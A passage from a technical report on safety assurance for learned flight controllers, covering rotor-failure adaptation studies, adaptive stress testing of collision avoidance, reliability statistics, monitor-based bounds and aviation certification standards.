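The strongest recent flight evidence for a learned policy comes from *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which a 330-gram quadcopter flew at speed through a series of waypoints. The encoder learned to produce a $z$ from which another network could predict the drone's next movement. Training covered thrust losses of 10% to 50% in any one rotor and took 53 minutes, because the simulator flew thousands of drones in parallel. The researchers first compared policies on 100 random simulated courses.

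| Thrust lost by one rotor | Policy trained on a healthy drone | Domain randomisation | Adaptation from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% success | over 96% | nearly 100% |
| 45% | 11% | over 96% | nearly 100% |
| 60%, outside the training range | 0% | 31% | over 70% |

For the real flights, the researchers replaced one propeller with a smaller one, which cut that rotor's thrust by about 30%, 45% or 70%. The policy made two flights at each level and completed all six. With so few flights, the failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

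The fault was also present from take-off, so these flights did not test a sudden failure. In the nearest equivalent, the researchers attached magnets to the drone while it hovered, raising its mass from 330 to 440 and then 550 grams. The policy adapted to each change. A motion-capture system supplied accurate positions throughout, which an outdoor drone would not have.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadcopters, then trained one small network to imitate them all. This network flew ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and coped with different propellers, though swapping a propeller is a milder change than losing one. Aurora, an aircraft developer, is building a learning controller called FALCON for aircraft and other vehicles with failed components, but its demonstration in late 2025 used two uncrewed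 boats.

### Losing a whole propeller

A quadcopter that loses a propeller can't balance the torques of its rotors, so it starts to spin. Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to hold altitude with the three remaining rotors, letting the drone spin and drift. They tested the controllers only in a MATLAB simulation that left out air resistance on the body.

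One controller, a neural network trained on more than 130,000 practice flights, hovered for about 170 seconds. The practice flights were the same length, so the test doesn't show what would happen after that. The other controller used dynamic programming, which scores the possible actions at each step and picks the highest-scoring one. Whenever the spin exceeded 10 radians per second, or about one and a half turns a second, it briefly stopped trying to hold altitude and used the rotors to slow the spin. The results section gives its hovering time as 3,000 seconds (50 minutes), but the conclusion gives it as up to ten minutes.

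Habib and colleagues did not compare their controllers with conventional ones, although their survey lists a conventional design from 2011 that kept a spinning quadcopter flying for 300 seconds. They plan to make that comparison and to test on hardware. Conventional control is also further ahead in flight tests. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports autonomous flights through cluttered rooms and forests with a failed rotor. That system detects the failure explicitly and plans with a physics-based model of the drone. Four plates on the airframe counteract the spin.

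### How much control remains

No controller can use force that the actuators can't produce. To hover level without spinning, a standard quadcopter needs a quarter of its weight from each rotor. If its maximum total thrust is $r$ times its weight, each healthy rotor can produce $r/4$ of the weight, so one rotor can lose at most a fraction

$$\delta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

of its thrust. The drone flown by Zhou and colleagues had an $r$ of 3.5, which gives a limit of 71%. Their most severe fault, a loss of about 70%, was therefore just within what the hardware allowed. A drone with an $r$ of 2 would reach the limit at 50%, whatever its policy had learned.

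Stuck surfaces impose similar limits. In the model used by Marquis and Farhood, the rolling force depends on the average deflection of the two ailerons. If one sticks at half deflection, fully deflecting the other the opposite way produces only a quarter of the normal rolling force in that direction. If one sticks at full deflection, no rolling force is left in that direction to counter a gust. The researchers therefore trained only with surfaces stuck at up to 50% of full deflection. Their tests with stuck surfaces had the same limit, and the erratic faults reached at most 70%, so the results don't cover a surface jammed near full deflection.

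### Late and wrong diagnoses

Diagnosing a fault takes time because the aircraft's behavior must first diverge from the model's predictions. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) gives an example in which a rudder sticks 1.5 seconds into the run. The controller starts updating its model only when the prediction error crosses a threshold, and tracking worsens briefly before the other surfaces take over. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, as with sensor checks.

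A small drone has little time to adapt to a failed motor. If the failure makes it tip over with an angular acceleration of 20 radians per second squared, it will have tilted by about 6 degrees after a tenth of a second and 52 degrees after three tenths.

Implicit adaptation has its own delay, because the history still contains data from before the failure. MAVEN's encoder ignores the order of its measurements, so it can't give recent ones more weight. In training, it drew on a store of up to 256 steps. If the store is the same size in flight, at 100 steps per second, some data from the healthy drone could influence $z$ for more than two and a half seconds after a failure.

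A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than no diagnosis. If Wafi's observer estimates a fault in a healthy actuator, subtracting that estimate from the command has the same effect as a real fault of that size in the opposite direction. This error could come from a faulty sensor or from a long gust that pushes the aircraft the way a weak motor would.

### From simulated faults to broken parts

A learned controller's success on one fault it never trained on is weak evidence that it will handle others. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) tested a learned drone controller in simulation with the thrust of the four rotors changed to between 80% and 110% of normal, a condition absent from its training. The controller still recovered from considerable pushes, though from a smaller range of them than with healthy rotors. A conventional controller that planned with a model of the healthy drone failed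 almost every time, but the comparison favours the learned controller because the conventional one received no estimate of the fault.

Real damage also differs from a change in $\lambda$ because a broken propeller is unbalanced and shakes the aircraft and its motion sensors. Many experiments leave out this vibration. The smaller propeller in the MAVEN flights reproduced a loss of thrust but not necessarily the vibration, and the team that cut 5% to 20% from its propellers rebalanced them carefully. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that domain randomisation lets policies tolerate only moderate modelling errors, and that refining the simulator with flight data requires repeated retraining.

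Damage tolerance also depends on the rest of the control software. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) reports 120 hovering flights of one small drone with up to 55% damage to a propeller. Another drone with different control software could not hover under manual control at 30% damage, a difference the paper attributes mainly to the software. A learned policy that sends its commands through such software, as MAVEN does, may therefore tolerate less damage on another drone.

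### What the stability proof covers

Wafi proves a limit on the observer's estimation error $e_k$. If the fault changes by at most $\delta$ per step, then

$$\lVert e_k \rVert \le M\rho^k \lVert e_0 \rVert + \frac{M\delta}{1-\rho},$$

where $M$ and $\rho$ depend on the observer's design and $\rho$ is below 1. The first term is the initial error, which dies away. The second remains for as long as the fault keeps changing. With $M = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the lasting error is at most 0.1, and a fault that changes ten times faster raises this limit to 1.

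The proof assumes a linear model of the drone near level hover, which becomes less accurate as the drone tilts. It also treats each fault as a slowly changing addition to the command. A motor that has lost half its effectiveness fits this description only if the commands change slowly, because the missing amount is always half of the current command. The observer can distinguish at most four faults at once because it has only four measurements. The proof covers the observer's estimates but not the learned policy that acts alongside them, so it doesn't show that the whole aircraft stays stable.

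### Why a policy that changes in flight is harder to approve

Developers can test a fixed set of controllers one by one. A drone with six motors might have one controller for normal flight and one for each failed motor, which makes seven controllers and 42 possible switches between them. The number of controllers grows quickly when faults vary in degree. Three surfaces that can each stick in nine positions would need 27 controllers for single faults and 243 more for pairs of faults.

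A frozen network that takes a diagnosis or an inferred $z$ as input avoids this growth. Its behaviour varies with the fault, but its weights stay the same, so developers can test the same function that will fly and restrict $z$ to the range they tested. MAVEN, RAPTOR and the policies of Kim and colleagues and of Marquis and Farhood work this way.

If the weights themselves change in flight, the tested network is only a starting point. Even ten weights with ten possible values each allow ten billion different controllers, and which one results depends on what happens during the flight. Some of the protections described earlier also stop working. A checksum can't verify weights that are supposed to change, and redundant computers have to learn exactly the same thing for their outputs to keep matching. Rules on models that change after approval therefore matter most for these systems.

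Researchers have flown learned controllers that adapt during flight. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) reports updating a quadcopter's policy during real flights to adapt to wind and an inaccurate model, though not to damage. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024), Konatala, Müller and colleagues report the first flights of a real-time reinforcement learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, a passenger jet. They identify verification and validation as a key obstacle to adoption.

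Between 2006 and 2008, a neural network on NASA's modified F-15 adjusted its weights in flight while one half of the horizontal tail was held still to imitate a failure. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the adaptation generally improved the pitch response. But in two of the three versions of the failure, one of the two pilots experienced roll oscillations, in which a pilot's corrections keep the aircraft rocking. The other pilot had none with the adaptation on, because the network had ended up with different weights.

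The researchers traced the oscillations to a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch control. Another weight could have offset it, but the network was set to ignore errors below a threshold so that it would not learn from noise, and the oscillations stayed below that threshold. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes how NASA responded in 2009 with a project to develop adaptive controllers that are easier to understand and verify.

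Limiting the network's weights reduces the number of controllers to test, and a backup controller helps protect the aircraft if the adaptation goes wrong. The F-15 had such limits, along with safety monitors in a separate flight-critical processor. However, one of its pitch weights usually reached its limit, which may have kept the network from restoring more of the normal pitch response.

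## Testing under stress and estimating the failure rate of the whole system

Safeguards that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. For example, a sensor check might take two seconds to confirm a fault that the backup controller must correct within half a second. So developers also test the complete system, including the agent, its safeguards and the aircraft. These tests are good at finding failures, but it is much harder to show that the remaining failures are as rare as aviation requires.

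### Simulated scenarios and combined faults

Most of this testing takes place in simulators, which can run thousands of flights at once without risk to anyone. The quality of the results depends on the scenarios, and collision avoidance has one of the best-developed methods for choosing them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how engineers tested ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic comes from numerical optimisation, not from training a neural network, but it poses much the same testing problem as a learned agent because nobody wrote its decisions as rules.

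The engineers drew their scenarios from encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft fly near one another. The models were built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of a model generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates each aircraft's next movement from its current one. New kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, may have too little traffic data, in which case modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

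The main result is the share of encounters that end in a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel et al., 2018) cites a set of 75 million simulated encounters in which this share was 3.6 in 10,000 for ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 for its predecessor, TCAS. Such figures are good evidence that one system is safer than another in the modelled traffic, but they aren't failure rates per flight hour, because most flight hours contain no encounter.

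Random sampling is impractical when failures are very rare. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per encounter takes billions of runs to measure. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose severe gusts affect one flight in 1,000, but the engineers put them in half of their runs. Each failure in a gust then counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them in gusts, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 10⁻⁴. Random sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce the same 50 failures. The estimate is too low if severe gusts are more common than one flight in 1,000, and it leaves out any danger that the simulator doesn't model.

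Combined faults are also difficult to test because there are so many of them. Twenty possible faults form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination can have different effects in different weather. Hazard analysis can help developers choose which combinations to test. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts one hazard analysis method to learned agents. The analyst lists ways a control action could be unsafe, such as coming too late or stopping too soon, and looks for them in simulated flights. The tested drone agent's success rate fell to 55% in a scenario with one tree and a medium wind.

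Checks on separate components can also miss a problem that is obvious in the whole system. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) reports simulations in which sensor disturbances found by an automated search cut a learned drone navigator's mission success rate from about 98% to 28–29%, although the monitors raised few alarms.

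### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing replaces random sampling with an adversary that tries to make the system fail. The adversary controls disturbances such as wind or the movements of other aircraft, and it looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Likelihood matters because almost any system will fail if the disturbances are extreme enough. At each step $t$, the adversary picks a disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives the score

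$$r_t = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ R_E & \text{if it ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the disturbance, $R_E$ is a reward for causing a failure, and $d$ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The last term guides the search, since a near miss scores better than a wide one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total score favours likely sequences. A failure caused by four independent disturbances, each with probability 0.1 (10⁻⁴ in total), scores higher than one caused by a single disturbance with probability 10⁻⁶.

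Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was too complicated for the search to control everything directly, so the search chose the seeds of the random-number generators instead. It therefore needed no access to the internals of ACAS X, which the researchers had only as a compiled program. The search tried up to 2,000 sequences for each two-aircraft encounter, returning more often to the promising ones.

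It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 among three. Few had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the first pilot took to respond. That pilot was by then below the other aircraft but followed the instruction to climb, and the reversal came too late. In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three flew the same vertical profile towards each other. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

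Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures involved very fast climbs or descents. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces needless alarms but leaves less time in these encounters.

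The search is useful for showing developers what to fix, but these figures are not failure rates. The search started from situations likely to lead to a near collision, and the adversary then chose the worst plausible continuation. A search that finds no failures also proves little, because it may have missed some. The simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always complied after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by a bad reading or by a pilot who ignored the instruction.

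Researchers have since used the method on other systems. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. In aviation, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports a predicted turn that continued about 3 nautical miles past the waypoint where it should have ended. *AutoODD* (2025) uses a different automated search to look for the conditions in which a learned system fails, in this case one that detects and tracks other aircraft.

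### Real computers and real flights

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft, so engineers can check whether the computer runs the software in time, which they can't do with a simulation on a desktop computer. The simulator generates the sensor signals, and the flight computer's commands move the simulated control surfaces. Engineers can cut a sensor signal, flood a data link or corrupt memory, as in the bit-flip experiments, and measure how long the system takes to respond. If a backup controller's margin assumes a half-second switch, they can check whether the switch takes longer when the processor is busy.

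Because the hardware is real, the test usually has to run in real time. Fifty test rigs running day and night for a year would log 438,000 hours. If no failures occurred, the developer could claim a failure rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, but only for the simulated conditions.

Flight tests avoid the simulator's errors but cover far fewer situations. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters in two main test campaigns. The flights revealed several performance problems and provided data to correct the simulations. Even if the system had not failed in any of the 279 encounters, its failure rate per encounter could have been as high as 1.1% at 95% confidence. The scripts also had to keep the aircraft safely apart, so they could not include the encounters in which failure was most likely.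 Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months of ordinary operations, which tested whether its alerts were acceptable but not how often it would fail in an emergency.

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, so it requires no sampling. For a neural network that reproduces the ACAS X logic, one such property is that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the other aircraft is below. Such a proof covers the network but not the radar that supplies its inputs, and someone must first think of the property.

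### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it survives $T$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the developer needs a test so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

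The table applies this to several targets. The last column uses Katz and colleagues' estimate that the world's jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | All jet transports together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3.5 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 5 months |
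| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 40 years |

A single failure during the test raises the time needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from about 3 billion to 4.7 billion hours. The test hours must also represent the conditions the system will face, because a million hours in clear air provide almost no evidence about how it performs in icing. If the developer retrains the network, the count should start again unless good evidence shows that the earlier hours still apply.

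Simulation can supply the required hours quickly, but it measures only the failure rate in the simulator. Ten thousand copies running at 1,000 times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. If the simulator leaves out a condition that causes one failure per 10 million real flight hours, the true rate is at least 100 times the target, and running the simulator longer will not reveal this.

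### Butler and Finelli's argument and the replies

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistics can't establish such low rates for software. Their example requirement was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

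They then considered two apparent shortcuts. The first is to estimate the failure rate from its trend as developers find and fix bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would need to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Retraining a network after each failure would also require too much testing, and it can make the network worse in situations it used to handle.

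The second shortcut is to run several versions and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably include no joint failure. A developer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, over 300 times too low. Measuring the joint failures directly would again take too many test hours.

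Their argument has an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test, such as emergency functions. Suppose an aircraft needs its ground-collision avoidance system once in 10,000 flight hours. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour then allows the system to fail in one emergency out of 100,000, and 300,000 simulated emergencies without a failure could support that rate. The simulation would still have to reproduce real emergencies accurately. The exception doesn't apply to an agent that steers fifty times a second throughout the flight.

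Other researchers accept the calculation but draw different conclusions from it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case and can reveal ways to reduce risk, though it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

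Developers can supplement test hours by proving that a simple program meets its specification, which supports the belief that it contains no dangerous fault. Suppose assessors are 90% sure of this and think that the program would otherwise fail once in 10,000 hours. After 30,000 hours without failure, the chance that the program is faulty drops from 10% to about 0.6%, and its expected failure rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is far lower than the 10⁻⁴ that the test could support alone, but much of the improvement comes from the assessors' initial 90% confidence. That confidence may be reasonable for a small monitor that watches a large neural network, but nobody could defend it for the network itself.

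### Pairing a complex channel with one that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) derived a bound on the failure probability of a whole system. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. The other was hard-wired and simple enough that such a claim might be credible.

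Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and assume that either can make the system safe. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails when needed, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The proof has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, so a system failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
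2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once $p_A$ is known, that fact gives no further information about whether A will fail on this occasion, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The third step would not work for two channels that both sometimes fail, because they may fail in the same difficult situations, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. A perfect channel avoids this problem because it never fails.

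Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for an aircraft function that runs continuously under a monitor, with A's failure rate per hour in place of $p_A$. If a learned agent would cause a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

This equals the airliner target for hazardous failures but is 100 times too high for catastrophic ones. About 30,000 representative hours without failure, which is feasible, could support the first number. The second is a judgement based on proofs, reviews and tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

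The bound also assumes that whatever the monitor triggers will work, so for a learned flight agent, "channel B" has to include the switch and the backup controller as well as the monitor. An out-of-distribution detector is certain to miss some dangerous inputs, so using one as the monitor makes $p_B$ equal to 1 and the bound no better than the agent's own failure rate.

Doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose assessors think there is a 1% chance that the developers misunderstood a requirement. If they did, the complex channel fails on 1% of demands and the simple one has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If they did not, both channels are faultless. The average values are then 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and multiplying these gives 10⁻⁷. But the correct average of the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times higher.

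Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term $C$ for causes that affect both channels:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1 - C)\,p_A p_B.$$

They suggest a cautious value of 10⁻⁵ for $C$, in line with the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With that value, the total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, so the shared term makes up 99% of it and a better monitor would hardly help. For monitored aircraft systems, they expect good design to keep the shared term much smaller. It would need to be very small, because an undetected fault in a shared sensor once in a million hours would raise the 10⁻⁷ in the example to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

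Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In a follow-up paper on such two-channel systems, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect". *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how to update a cautious estimate after a series of demands without failure.

### When the monitor intervenes needlessly

The bound covers failures that the monitor misses but not needless interventions, which the main channel cannot prevent because the monitor can override it. Suppose the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes it intervene needlessly once in 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then 10⁻⁶ needless interventions per hour. If one in 10,000 of them causes an accident, the added risk is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the intervention is always catastrophic, as cutting power just after take-off would be, the added risk is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times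 the risk of a missed failure in the earlier example.

Even a monitor that works exactly as specified can intervene at the wrong time if the specification is poor. On 12 May 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data because its designers thought the aircraft would never roll that fast. The aircraft did roll that fast, so the monitor reset part of the electronics as specified, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a time during the recovery.

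Precautions against false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London began to lose engine power because the tanks feeding some of the engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that should have moved the fuel could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and should seldom cause false alarms.

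### A drone swarm that keeps working after a fault

The bound treats an imperfect monitor as useless, which is usually too pessimistic. Another approach is to estimate the system's coverage of faults. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage to analyse a proposed swarm of search-and-rescue drones. Nobody has built or flown the swarm, so the results are theoretical.

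Each drone has a mission computer that runs the complex swarm-planning software and a pair of flight computers that keep it in the air. A separate safety monitor has its own hardware and its own link to the flight computers, so it can still send commands if the main data network is jammed with messages. The monitor has design assurance level B, the flight software level C and the swarm planner level D. The monitor summarises the drone's condition in three health states:

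| Part | What the monitor detects | Health state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A motor not turning at the commanded speed, or low battery voltage | Degraded | Limit the drone's speed |
| Navigation | Poor satellite positioning | Failed | Land |
| Communication | Missing or weak signals from the swarm | Failed | Return to base |

The planner uses these states to reassign work. Each drone bids for each task, and the lowest bid wins. The bid is the distance to the task plus a penalty for poor health. For a drone with degraded propulsion, the penalty is infinite for tasks that need agility and moderate for relaying radio messages. If the moderate penalty is 200 metres, a degraded drone 100 metres from a relay position bids 300 and beats a healthy drone 500 metres away. The swarm is fail-operational because it keeps searching and still gets some use from the damaged drone.

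In the worked example, a motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects this within 50 milliseconds and has adjusted the controls by 100. The other drones know by 200 milliseconds and have divided up the search area by 500. The 100-millisecond limit comes from the time the drone takes to tilt by 30 degrees, after which the design assumes that it is beyond recovery. If the fault makes it tilt with angular acceleration $\alpha$, that time is

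$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.52}{\alpha}},$$

where 0.52 is 30 degrees in radians. The example values for a severe fault in a 10-kilogram drone give an $\alpha$ of 120 radians per second squared and a $\tau$ of 93 milliseconds. This is slightly less than the 100 milliseconds that the design allows, so for that drone the monitor would act just too late.

### How much coverage the swarm needs

To estimate how often a drone would crash out of control, Giacomossi and colleagues use a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with a fixed rate of moving from one to another. Such models are common in reliability engineering. This one has three states: normal, degraded but under control, and crashed. Faults in the flight computer occur at a rate $\lambda$. A share $C$ of them, the coverage, leads to the degraded state, and the rest lead directly to a crash. Adding the monitor's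 own dangerous hardware failures, $\lambda_m$, gives

$$\lambda_{\text{crash}} \approx \lambda(1 - C) + \lambda_m.$$

The target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour. With an assumed $\lambda$ of 10⁻⁴ and $\lambda_m$ of 10⁻⁸,

$$10^{-4}(1 - C) + 10^{-8} < 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C > 0.9991.$$

The monitor may therefore miss or mishandle at most nine faults in 10,000. This makes $\lambda(1-C)$ equal to 10⁻⁴ × 0.0009, or 9 × 10⁻⁸, and the monitor's own failures account for the remaining 10⁻⁸. The required $C$ rises to 0.99991 if faults are ten times as common and falls to 0.991 if they are ten times as rare.

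The fault rate covers only the flight computer, although the worked example is about a motor. If each of a drone's six motors also failed once in 10,000 hours, the total fault rate would be 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and the required coverage about 0.99987. The model also leaves out dangerous choices by a planner whose hardware is working. It assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, but a shared power supply could cause both to fail together.

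The formula leaves out second faults in a drone that is already degraded. Giacomossi and colleagues justify this by calculating a 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ chance of such a fault during a ten-minute return flight. They call this lower than the 10⁻⁷ target, but it is 170 times higher. Their conclusion still holds because the drone first has to become degraded, which happens at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Multiplying the two gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well below the target. In the worked example, however, the damaged drone stays on as a radio relay. If it stays for an hour and its damage raises the rate of further faults to 10⁻³, second faults alone would bring the failure rate up to the target.

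The analysis of collisions between drones has a larger gap. The hazard table sets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for these collisions, but the argument about corrupted planner data compares the result with 10⁻⁷. If corrupted data occurred at 10⁻⁴ per hour and the monitor were the only protection, the monitor would need a coverage of 0.99999 to meet the stricter target. The drones' collision-avoidance software would lower the required coverage, but the model doesn't include an estimate of how much.

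Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that only fault injection on real hardware can confirm the monitor's coverage. To support a coverage of 0.9991 at 95% confidence, the monitor would have to handle about 3,300 injected faults without a miss. The test would also have to inject each kind of fault in the same proportion as it occurs in service. If 1% of real faults were of a kind that the test left out and the monitor could not detect, coverage would be at most 0.99, and the crash rate would be about ten times the target.

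## How aviation authorities and standards assess these safeguards

Before an aircraft with a learned agent can enter service, its developer has to convince an aviation authority that the agent and its safeguards are safe enough. The authority mostly reviews the developer's evidence instead of repeating the tests. It looks at how the developer identified the hazards, chose the architecture and checked the finished system. The established methods for these steps were developed for conventional systems and only partly apply to a learned agent.

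### From hazard to evidence

Four industry standards guide the assessment: ARP4754B for the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP4761A for safety assessment, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronic hardware. The FAA and EASA recognise this family of standards as a way to comply with the law, though the standards are not laws themselves.

Suppose a company is developing an automatic landing system for an airliner. Its safety analysts start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what could go wrong with each function and grades the consequences. One entry is a wrong nose-down command close to the ground. The crew would have no time to correct it, so the analysts grade it catastrophic. The system must then meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, no single failure may cause the condition, and the function needs design assurance level A.

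The analysts next examine the proposed architecture. They draw a fault tree, which traces a failure condition back to the combinations of faults that could produce it, and look for shared causes such as a common power supply. If the design falls short, the engineers change it, perhaps by adding a computer or a monitor. They then divide the requirements among pieces of software and hardware and assign each piece a development assurance level. Once the system is built, the analysts repeat the assessment with test results and better estimates of failure rates.

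*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that the software assurance in DO-178 derives directly from these system requirements. A high-level software requirement might limit the pitch command to 10 degrees nose-down. A low-level requirement describes the comparison that enforces the limit, and a few lines of code implement it. Developers trace each requirement down to the code and each piece of code back up to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests exercised, because code that no test reached may be doing something the requirements don't include.

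The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the software level, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the code. Level D doesn't require this coverage, and developers don't have to verify the code against low-level requirements.

### Where learned behaviour breaks the chain

The code that multiplies a neural network's inputs by its weights is ordinary software, and developers can trace it to requirements in the usual way. But the weights determine what the aircraft does, and because training produces them, no engineer can point to a requirement that explains why a particular weight is 0.25.

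Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage measurements don't help either, since a single test can activate every neuron. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have a commercial interest in a workable approval process, but regulators on both sides of the Atlantic agree with their assessment.

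Earlier test results may no longer apply once developers move the trained network to the aircraft, because the flight computer may store the weights with less precision than the computers used for training. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.7 and the flight computer has 8 bits for each, neighbouring values are about 0.006 apart. Rounding shifts the weights slightly, and the developer has to show that the resulting policy still behaves like the one that passed the tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checks on separate pieces of software or hardware can't establish this. Developers have to compare the two versions after integration.

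EASA replaces the missing links with learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the training data, the learning process and the model's performance. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. Learning assurance adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, so the combined diagram looks like a W.

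The developer also has to define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest guidance, describes this domain as a substitute for traceability. An engineer can't trace an output to the requirement that produced it, but can tell whether it came from conditions the developer declared and tested.

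### When a monitor can lower the agent's level

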